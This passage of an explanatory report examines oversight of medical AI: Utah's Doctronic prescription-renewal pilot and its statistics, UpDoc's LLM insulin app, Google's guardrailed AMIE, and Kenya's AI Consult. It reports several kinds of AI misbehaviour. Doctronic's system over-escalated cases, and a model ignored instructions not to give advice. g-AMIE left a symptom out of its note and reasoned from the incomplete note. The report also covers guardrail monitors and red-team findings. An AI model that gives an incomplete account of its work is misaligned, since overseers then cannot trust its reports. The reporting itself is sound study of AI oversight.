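The state has since tightened the first step. Under the agreement, the whole list of drugs could advance after 250 patients. According to the FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the AI office approves. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the original list, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advanced. This is an improvement, but a group can still contain very different drugs. Lisinopril, which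 can raise potassium, could advance based largely on reviews of prescriptions for amlodipine, which does not.

Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires a doctor to review every decision. In April 2026, state officials described phase two as review soon after the prescription goes out, and did not mention sampling. The difference matters because a full review of 1,000 patients would provide the first substantial evidence about renewals that no doctor had approved beforehand.

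### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

The agreement's 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the FAQ mentions up to two extensions, which fits what Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, has said: companies can take part for one to three years. According to the FAQ as it stood on 24 October, the AI office still had to decide on any continuation. The wider scheme was growing. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported on 9 October that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. An extension for Doctronic therefore seems likely, but it is uncertain whether the software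 was still handling renewals in December.

### The first five months of results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Doctors thought that 69% of the escalated cases had needed a doctor and that the AI had been too cautious about the rest.

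At these rates, 1,000 requests would turn out as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI escalates, doctor finds this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalates, doctor finds this too cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals in the third row are the worrying ones, though not all of them would have caused harm, since a missing test result might have been normal. A doctor can hold them back in phase one, but in phase three they would go straight to the pharmacy, and a monthly review of 5–10% of renewals would probably include only one or two of them.

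The risk ratings are more reassuring. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors on a published scale of medical risk, and none was above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's three-month progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the company supplied these ratings itself, and they covered only the early cases.

The excess caution takes up doctors' time, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Doing so would move some of the 87 cases into the approved rows, but it could also add to the 22. The existing figures would not show by how much, because they come from the system before the change. IDx-DR's developers avoided this problem by locking their software before the trial. The AI office said publicly that it was not rushing to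 reduce the caution.

### What 250 patients can show

Suppose that doctors review the first 250 patients and none suffers serious harm. If each patient independently has a risk *p* of serious harm, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The rule of three gives about the same figure: after *n* cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*. A phase one without serious harm would therefore be compatible with a risk as high as one in 83.

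If the next 1,000 patients were also unharmed, the upper limit on the risk would fall to about 0.24%, or one in 417. To rule out a risk above one in 10,000, Doctronic would need about 30,000 patients without a serious event. The new rule of 250 prescriptions per group provides more evidence overall, but the limit within any one group is still about 1.2%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every serious harm. After three months, the AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. But a patient whose potassium rises during a 90-day supply may go to a hospital where nobody knows about the pilot, so a count of reported incidents is weaker evidence than a study that follows every patient.

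Even a large, well-monitored phase one would measure how the AI and the doctors perform together. At the reported rates, doctors would query about 65 of every 720 recommended renewals, probably the riskiest ones. If no patients are harmed, those queries may be much of the reason, and nobody would make them in phase three.

The agreement rates also have weaknesses. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals from information that the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new diagnosis, the doctor would not know about it either, and the two would agree. Automation bias may also have inflated the agreement. Second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first doctor had disagreed with the AI, so their review could raise the agreement rate, as it did from 91% to 97%, but could not lower it. They might have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first doctor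 approved if they had reviewed those too.

Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. To test this properly, two doctors would have to judge the same cases independently, without seeing the AI's recommendation. The results made public in May do not describe such a comparison.

The slides list an independent evaluation and outside validation of Doctronic's reported data as "initiated". Fierce Healthcare also reported that the evaluation had begun, but the October FAQ contained no findings from it. In a third-party red-team report, testers who deliberately tried to make the system misbehave identified potential vulnerabilities, but the AI office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

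Before the launch, the main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, conducted by Doctronic's own staff. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed the state's commerce department. They are poor evidence about renewals because someone with a sore throat has a new problem to describe, while a patient on lisinopril may have had a change that causes no symptoms. Bressman told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, and that the state was mostly taking the company at its word.

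### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licensing, recommended in a letter of 20 April 2026 that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The two agencies replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026).

| The board's letter | The state's reply |
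| --- | --- |
| The board learned of the pilot only once it was live | Several medical professionals reviewed it beforehand and prompted many changes; the state wants to involve the board more |
| Every refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making | The AI makes a comprehensive assessment in every phase, and cannot change treatment |
| Patients may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years | Renewals last 30 to 90 days, and patients must see a doctor at regular intervals, in person or by telehealth |
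| Financial motives overrode the duty to protect patients | The state has no interest in any company's financial outcome |
| The state should suspend the pilot immediately | It will not, because doctors review every renewal in phase one |

The board has the better case on consultation. In their reply, the agencies did not dispute that the board learned of the pilot late, and medical professionals chosen by the AI office are no substitute for the body that advises on licensing. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. The board also dated the agreement to 6 January, the day of the public announcement, although the parties had signed it more than two months earlier. The agencies had a procedural objection to the board's letter, which 11 of the 14 members had signed. They argued that state law required the members to deliberate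 in an open meeting.

The second dispute is over what counts as reassessment. The AI's eight-part assessment includes the side effects, interactions and effectiveness that the board lists, so on paper the AI is more thorough than a doctor who clicks through a queue of requests. But the board also mentions adjusting doses. A doctor who sees that 10 mg no longer controls a patient's blood pressure can raise the dose, while the AI has to recognise the problem and escalate it. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so if the AI relies on the patient's impression that the tablets are working, it may renew a dose that is too low.

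The limit on each renewal partly addresses the concern about outdated treatment. How much it helps depends on how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a doctor, and the agreement specifies only "a limited number", which varies by drug. The state addressed only its own financial interest, not that of Doctronic, which gains if its software can do more without a doctor.

The state's reason for refusing to suspend the pilot was sound at the time, because a doctor was approving every renewal, but it will no longer apply once the pilot enters phase two. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety for independent use. It said a test should also look for clinically significant problems the AI misses, and it urged the board to oppose autonomous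 renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe.

In response to the dispute, the state removed flecainide and butalbital from the list and set up a working group with the board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now lists members of relevant boards among the outside reviewers. Smith had warned in particular about blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In the May memo, the AI office proposed that the chatbot ask about bleeding and planned procedures before each renewal of these drugs, and escalate if the patient reports either. It also proposed a doctor's visit with a kidney test at about 90 days, then reviews twice a year. It proposed banning automatic renewal of short courses of steroids.

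### The case for access

Supporters of the pilot point to the harm done when people run out of medicine. The memo cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100–300 billion, and a finding that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Medical Economics (2026) reports survey data, cited by Doctronic, in which new patients in large US cities waited about 26 days on average for an appointment. Someone who has run out of lisinopril may go untreated for those weeks, and any comparison with the AI should include that harm.

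However, a chatbot could achieve less than the headline figures suggest. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem, and that share includes people who cannot afford their medicine. Faster renewals would not help them, or people who stop taking tablets because of side effects. After three months, the AI office had anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages, but no robust evidence of benefit.

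The memo's best argument is a comparison between the AI and existing ways of renewing prescriptions. Many clinics approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, using only the pharmacy's records. An AI that asks eight sets of questions might do better than some of these. But the AI office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. The pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know the patient, and a full record matters most in long-term treatment.

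Utah's AI office considered three options for dealing with the missing records. It could let Doctronic renew a prescription only if the company obtained the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free telehealth visit. It could have Doctronic recommend one of these steps and record why a patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. The office chose the second option, partly because a strict requirement might exclude the people with the worst access to care.

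It also argued that a strict rule would add little safety, since the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list in the agreement includes two drugs that need it, lisinopril and the diuretic spironolactone. Both raise potassium, and they are particularly risky in combination. The memo itself proposes a blood test and a doctor's visit for chlorthalidone, another diuretic on the list, but nothing equivalent for lisinopril or spironolactone. Requiring a recent potassium result for these two drugs would protect patients without demanding medical records from everyone on vitamin D.

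The disagreement over access is also about what kind of task a renewal is. Fortune (2026) quotes Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, as hoping to learn where AI can be used in "low-risk interactions". John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the magazine that medicine involves judgement, context and accountability as well as reaching an answer. Each description fits some of the 192 drugs, because renewing a hay fever tablet requires little judgement and renewing a blood thinner can require a lot.

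### The FDA's position

Utah's waiver does not change federal law, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. The device exemption does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients, and some experts think Doctronic's AI is subject to FDA regulation. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

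The FDA's hands-off approach may not outlast the current administration. In practice, the state's agreement is the main check on this system before it reaches patients, although the AI office presents its pilots as complementing federal oversight. The missing pass marks and unfinished independent evaluation are therefore more serious than they would be if a federal reviewer had already tested the software.

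### From one pilot to many

Mello thinks most of the drugs in the pilot are low-risk. She is more concerned about scope creep, in which acceptance of one narrow use leads quickly to a much larger role for AI. Pavelle has already told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe.

Utah has approved several other medical pilots. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, may use AI to renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. Legion's system cannot renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it escalates immediately if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Only stable patients qualify, according to the office's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. A third company, August AI, also has a renewal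 pilot.

Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's sets pass marks. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's rate of 91%, or 97% by a more generous count, would have failed the first test. The two companies may not count agreement in exactly the same way, but it is hard to see why Doctronic, whose drug list includes blood thinners, should have a looser standard than Legion, whose list is limited to psychiatric maintenance drugs.

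Two further pilots go beyond renewals. Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and other topical treatments, and Expect Fitness may use AI to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. The state describes a stricter first stage for new prescriptions, in which two independent doctors approve each one. After hundreds of cases, doctors can review prescriptions retrospectively if they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has not missed any of the conditions that should make it stop. This threshold is lower than Legion's, although starting a treatment involves more judgement than continuing one. The low risk of acne creams is a reasonable justification for the lower threshold, but it would not apply to a drug such as lisinopril.

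More pilots may follow. In slides for the medical board, members were asked to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The slides also listed possible permanent arrangements, including AI that works under a doctor's supervision and a licence for AI that would combine FDA-evaluated training with a "digital residency" monitored by the state. The licence is close to the scheme that Bressman and colleagues proposed, and would require evidence before granting authority, whereas in Doctronic's case the authority came first.

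Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services permanently. Perrone reports that many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Adam Meier, the institute's director for health policy, attributes resistance mainly to economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Doctors do have an economic interest in keeping the power to prescribe, but their questions about missing laboratory results and the 22 renewals in 1,000 that neither doctor found appropriate still need answers.

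## Two systems that leave the treatment decision to a clinician: UpDoc and AMIE

Doctronic's software decides case by case whether to renew a prescription. Two other systems use a language model to talk to patients but leave the treatment decision to a clinician. UpDoc, an app for people who inject insulin, follows dosing rules that the clinician sets in advance. In a supervised version of AMIE, a research system from Google, the model interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, but the patient receives no advice until a clinician has decided on treatment.

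### One insulin adjustment in UpDoc

Suppose the patient on lisinopril also has type 2 diabetes and injects 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening. The dose needs to control blood glucose without causing hypoglycaemia, a low glucose level that can lead to confusion or loss of consciousness. Clinicians therefore start with a low dose and raise it in small steps, based on the patient's glucose before breakfast.

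The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a web portal for clinicians, a mobile app for patients, and a cloud application that connects them. In the portal, the clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and how to handle non-emergency high or low readings. The cloud application has a Conversation Service, which interacts with the patient, and a separate Clinical Service.

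The summary never mentions a language model. UpDoc (2026) announced in June, six months after the clearance, that the app uses one. Steptoe, a law firm, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the same inputs always give the same result. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the regulatory consultancy Innolitics uses the FDA's documents and UpDoc's patents to reconstruct how data likely flows through the system. If that reconstruction is right, one adjustment would go roughly as follows, with made-up numbers.

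1. The doctor sets a target of 80–130 mg/dL before breakfast and a maximum dose of 40 units. If the average of three mornings is above the target, the dose rises by 2 units. If any reading is below 70, it falls by 4.
2. After readings of 158 and 151 on the previous two mornings, the patient tells the app that today's was 162 and that last night's injection went ahead as planned.
3. The language model turns this into structured data: fasting glucose 162, dose taken, no symptoms. It may ask the patient to confirm.
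4. The Clinical Service averages the three readings, gets 157, and applies the doctor's rule. The new dose is 22 units.
5. The Conversation Service tells the patient to take 22 units this evening. The doctor can follow the readings in the portal.

No clinician approves the dose of 22 units. If the dose is the decision being rated, UpDoc is at level 5 on the scale of autonomy, or level 4 if the doctor checks the portal afterwards. But the doctor has already made the judgement behind the dose, and the plan could not take effect without that judgement, which fits level 3. Some health systems similarly have nurses or pharmacists adjust doses under a protocol. Doctronic's software has to determine whether a patient's answers justify a renewal, whereas UpDoc's only has to do arithmetic with the doctor's numbers, provided it has the right readings.

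### What the FDA reviewed

UpDoc gives instructions to patients, so it could not use the exemption for decision support. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December, 85 days after receiving the application, through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older system that also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. The entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose".

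The decision summary lists "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable". The FDA instead reviewed usability studies, in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, and documents on the software's design, testing, risks and cybersecurity. It concluded that people could use UpDoc without errors that would compromise safety. The summary does not report the number of participants or how often the software misunderstood a spoken reading.

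That is much less clinical evidence than the FDA had for the eye-screening system IDx-DR, which was tested in a trial with 900 people. The difference makes sense if UpDoc is a familiar dose calculator with a new way of entering data. Digital Health Insights reports a law firm's view that separating the conversation from the clinical engine seems to make validation easier. But the conversation is the new part, and the public record contains the least evidence about it and does not identify the model. According to Innolitics, the trade press reported in January 2024 that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google models, but the product may have changed.

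The lack of any mention of language models may explain why people could still say in April 2026 that the FDA had authorised no generative AI. Innolitics, writing on the day of UpDoc's announcement, could not tell whether the company meant the December clearance or a newer one. McGuireWoods and the trade outlet HLTH (2026) connect the announcement to the December clearance.

The FDA also accepted a plan that lets the company make certain kinds of update without a new application. UpDoc may raise the maximum dose that a clinician can set, change how many readings go into an average, change which symptoms count as hypoglycaemia, or add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass all of the company's tests. Data from a new source, such as another glucose monitor, must match manually entered values exactly. These conditions are strict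 for the arithmetic, but adding a language mostly affects the conversation, for which the summary requires only that changes preserve "system accuracy", without giving a figure.

### The Stanford insulin trial

Innolitics traces UpDoc to a randomised trial at four Stanford primary care clinics. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, in which 32 adults with type 2 diabetes each received an Amazon smart speaker. For 16 of them, a clinician chose a dosing protocol and the speaker ran a daily check-in. In about two minutes, it asked about recent glucose readings and insulin use, then told the patient what dose to take next. For the other 16, the speaker only gave reminders to fill in an online log, and their clinicians adjusted the insulin as usual.

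| Over eight weeks | Voice system | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as instructed, according to patients' logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Reached the glucose target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

Both groups saw a clinician about their diabetes 1.3 times on average, so the extra dose changes did not depend on extra appointments. This is a good argument for having clinicians set the dosing rules in advance. Patients on insulin often wait three to six months between appointments, and a rule applied every day can help them more than a doctor's judgement twice a year. Clinicians still changed the protocol for 4 of the 16 patients, for example by adjusting the target or the maximum dose.

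The size of the benefit is uncertain. Glucose levels in the usual-care group rose during the trial, which may have exaggerated the difference. A gap in a patient's log could also mean either a missed injection or a missed entry. The trial was much too small to establish safety. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but only 16 patients used the voice system, so the risk could still be as high as about 17% per patient over eight weeks.

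The more important limitation for UpDoc is that the Stanford system ran on Alexa with fixed rules and contained no language model. The trial therefore supports the idea of frequent adjustments under a doctor's protocol, but it did not test whether a language model gathers the readings correctly.

### When the glucose value is wrong

Innolitics argues that, with a fixed dosing algorithm, the main danger is that the model will fail to extract and route the right facts, rather than that it will invent a dose.

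Suppose today's reading was really 62, but the software records 162. The patient has hypoglycaemia, and the doctor's rule would lower the dose to 16 units. Instead, the Clinical Service correctly applies the rule to the wrong number and raises the dose to 22. The patient also does not get the instructions for treating low glucose. A check for impossible values would not catch the error, because 162 is plausible after 158 and 151. The 40-unit maximum would not stop the increase either, since 22 is well below it.

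Errors about context can be just as harmful. If the patient took the reading after breakfast and the model records it as a fasting value, the dose may rise unnecessarily. If the patient says, "I think I forgot a couple of nights," and the model records those doses as taken, the high readings will look like evidence that 20 units is too little. The dose then goes up, and once the patient starts injecting every night again, they get more insulin than the doctor's rule was meant to give. A patient's mention of feeling "a bit shaky" may be a sign of hypoglycaemia, but the safety protocol can respond only if the model recognises it as one.

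The last step can fail too if the language model writes the final message freely, because it could state the wrong dose after a correct calculation. A safer design would insert the calculated number into a fixed sentence. The public documents do not specify which method UpDoc uses.

Some of these errors are easy to reduce. UpDoc can take readings directly from a Bluetooth glucose meter or a continuous monitor, so nobody has to say or interpret the number. The app can also read a spoken value back to the patient. But a meter can't detect whether the patient has eaten or skipped an injection, so the conversation still matters.

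Even if the software misrecorded only one reading in 1,000, a patient who reported a reading every day would have a 31% chance of at least one error in a year (1 − 0.999^365). Most errors would be harmless, since recording 158 as 159 rarely changes anything. Patients also make mistakes, and they reported nearly all the data in the Stanford trial themselves. A useful study would compare readings that patients speak to a language model with readings that they type or write down, checking both against the meter's memory. The FDA's summary reports no such comparison.

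### AMIE: an interview without advice

Insulin dosing is well suited to decisions made in advance because the doctor knows the diagnosis and can write down a rule. Neither is true when a patient reports a new symptom, such as dizziness. Google's supervised system addresses such cases by separating the interview from the advice.

In earlier simulations, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) gave patients a diagnosis directly. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) introduced a restricted version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. It may not give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis tailored to the patient or a recommendation about what to do, including medicines, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. It consists of three agents, all using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

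- The dialogue agent interviews the patient. It first takes a general history, then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. Finally, it summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.
- The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times.
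- The note agent writes the medical record after the interview, along with a draft message that tells the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.

The dialogue agent also has instructions not to give advice, but the researchers did not think instructions were enough. An anxious patient may press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may provide one. In an experiment by Weissman and colleagues, models kept giving device-like advice despite examples of what was allowed, which suggests that adding a separate check was sensible. On about 1,300 replies from earlier AMIE conversations, the check matched medical students' labels 96% of the time. The three students agreed with one another only 80% of the time, so the line between advice and information is partly a matter of opinion.

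A doctor then opens the case in a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The note follows the standard SOAP format: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment), and the plan. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Google designed the screen with ten outpatient doctors, all of whom wanted the SOAP format and access to the conversation.

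This is level 3. If a patient on lisinopril reports dizziness, g-AMIE can ask about fainting, fluid intake and other medicines. It can also draft advice to reduce the dose, but the patient receives that advice only if the doctor sends it.

### Sixty simulated consultations

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with trained actors as patients. Under British guidance, physician associates are expected to handle the conditions in half of the scenarios independently, but not those in the other half. Actors repeated each scenario with g-AMIE and two comparison groups: 20 early-career primary care doctors, and a mixed group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Both groups had to interview by text, withhold advice, and write a note and a message for review. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and independent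 doctors rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing doctor, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

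The 10% of interviews in which g-AMIE may have given advice were borderline. None was judged to definitely contain advice, whereas 15% of the early-career doctors' interviews and 5% of the other group's were. In one ambiguous case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. But only one person rated each interview, and another rater might well have classified some of them differently.

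Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation. This comparison is approximate because the consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study, and it excludes any follow-up consultation that the reviewer requested. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing those of the human groups, probably because its notes were longer. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) also reports that doctors found reviewing mentally demanding.

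The comparison with clinicians is less meaningful than the table suggests. Doctors learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and normally share it. Nobody had trained these doctors to withhold it, and they also had to type. The researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, and a later Google simulation supports this. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) describes a successor that talks to patients by live audio and video, with a "Planner" module that monitors what the "Talker" module says. In 120 simulated calls, primary care doctors did better than the AI overall, especially at identifying warning signs. In the text study, g-AMIE had covered more of the warning signs than either human group (64%, against 40% and 52%), so some of its advantage probably came from the format.

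### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary.

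The rule against individual advice did not apply here. AMIE told patients which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, which next steps they might discuss at the appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live by screen sharing, could stop it, and spoke to the patient immediately afterwards. This is closest to level 4, because the patient could read a mistaken diagnosis before the doctor could correct it. But the delay was very short, and AMIE presented the diagnoses as tentative.

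The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They clarified or corrected something in three cases, one of them because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. For the 98 patients who attended their appointment, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis 90% of the time, and its first choice was correct 56% of the time. Raters who did not know whether a management plan came from AMIE or a clinician found AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither patients nor clinicians saw these plans during the study.

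This evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had no control group. It excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone who needed emergency care, so it could not test the cases in which a wrong answer would be most dangerous. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one. The clinicians compared with AMIE also had access to its list of diagnoses, so some of the similarity may be due to AMIE's influence on them.

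The study also showed that review can fail for ordinary reasons. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. These patients still saw a clinician, but in a system that relied on that reading as its safeguard, about a quarter of the cases would have had no safeguard.

Google's next study is a randomised comparison with standard care. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February with Included Health, a telehealth provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as under way.

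### Whether the draft steers the doctor

In g-AMIE's workflow, the doctor formally makes the decision but starts from a finished diagnosis, a plan and a ready-to-send message. A sceptic could say the model has already made the decision and the doctor merely signs off on it. In one case, g-AMIE omitted a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen from its note, then argued from the incomplete note that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. The pain was in the transcript, but a doctor who read only the note would have seen a coherent argument for the wrong conclusion.

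The high acceptance rate fits this objection, but it would also be high if the drafts were good. The edits are more informative, because they show that doctors were engaged but that much of their work did not improve the decision. Doctors thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change, and the researchers found that doctors consistently corrected invented details. Yet the edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The raters also judged that doctors had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Many edits only shortened the text, sometimes by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis.

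Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The reviewers had no special training for the task and could only send the message or request a follow-up, when they might have preferred to order a blood test or call the patient. Some useful edits, such as adding a warning about when to seek urgent care, are hard to score. Reviewers and raters may have had different clinical settings in mind. There may also be a statistical effect, because g-AMIE's diagnoses started at a high level and changes were more likely to make them worse, while the human groups' weaker drafts had more room to improve. The researchers expect results to improve as doctors become familiar with the system.

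These are reasonable explanations for the disappointing edits, but they do not rule out steering. To test for it, the study would have needed another group of doctors who read the interview and wrote down their own diagnosis before seeing the draft. If the two groups reached different conclusions, the draft would be steering the doctors who saw it immediately. In Boston, clinicians who had read AMIE's material thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25 of 44 cases. Such a system is meant to influence clinicians, and its influence can be beneficial, but the supervisors themselves warned about anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first diagnosis one hears.

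Other research suggests that the order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions may not be decisive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. Average results can obscure the cases in which the AI is wrong, though, and the same paper cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate.

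One remedy is to hide the assessment, plan and message until the doctor has entered a provisional diagnosis. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) studied a similar sequence, in which five junior specialists made their own diagnosis first and used the AI's suggestions mainly to correct it. In the cockpit, this would make disagreements with the AI visible, but the extra time might cancel much of the system's 40% time saving. A clinic could use it only for serious symptoms or for a random sample of cases.

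### Deciding in advance and deciding afterwards

In UpDoc, a misheard reading can change the dose the same evening without anyone seeing it, but only within the limits of the doctor's rule. A misheard symptom in g-AMIE can lead to almost any diagnosis or treatment, but a doctor has a chance to notice the mistake first. Safety therefore depends mainly on accurate data and a well-chosen rule in UpDoc, and on how carefully the doctor reads in g-AMIE.

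The two systems also differ in how much work they save. With UpDoc, a doctor who has set up an insulin plan does not have to approve each of the seven or so changes that follow, although someone still has to monitor the patient and revise the plan. With g-AMIE, a doctor has to review every new case. A clinic under pressure can shorten that review without changing the software, and the system would still nominally be level 3.

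A clinic could use both approaches for the patient on lisinopril. The doctor might authorise renewals at 10 mg for a year, provided that the latest potassium result is normal, home blood pressure readings are within a set range, and the patient is not pregnant and has no new symptoms. The software would check these conditions and renew the prescription if they were met, much as UpDoc applies an insulin rule. If the patient reported dizziness, the authorisation would no longer apply, so the software would interview the patient and pass the results to the doctor. The language model would still have to recognise "I've been a bit wobbly lately" as a new symptom. If it didn't, the software would renew the prescription even though the doctor had not authorised renewals for a patient with new symptoms.

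## Whether clinicians catch the model's errors

Most of the safeguards described so far, such as g-AMIE's review screen and the first phase of Utah's pilot, depend on a clinician who can overrule the software, so they help only if the clinician notices when it is wrong. Evidence from clinics in Kenya suggests that a language model can reduce clinicians' errors, but an experiment in Pakistan suggests that a faulty one makes doctors perform worse.

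### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe independently. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's work. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study.

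The clinical officer types notes as usual. Whenever they move on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to the model. A coloured signal comes back in under three seconds on average.

- Green is a tick, which means that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell for moderate concerns, and the clinician can choose whether to open it.
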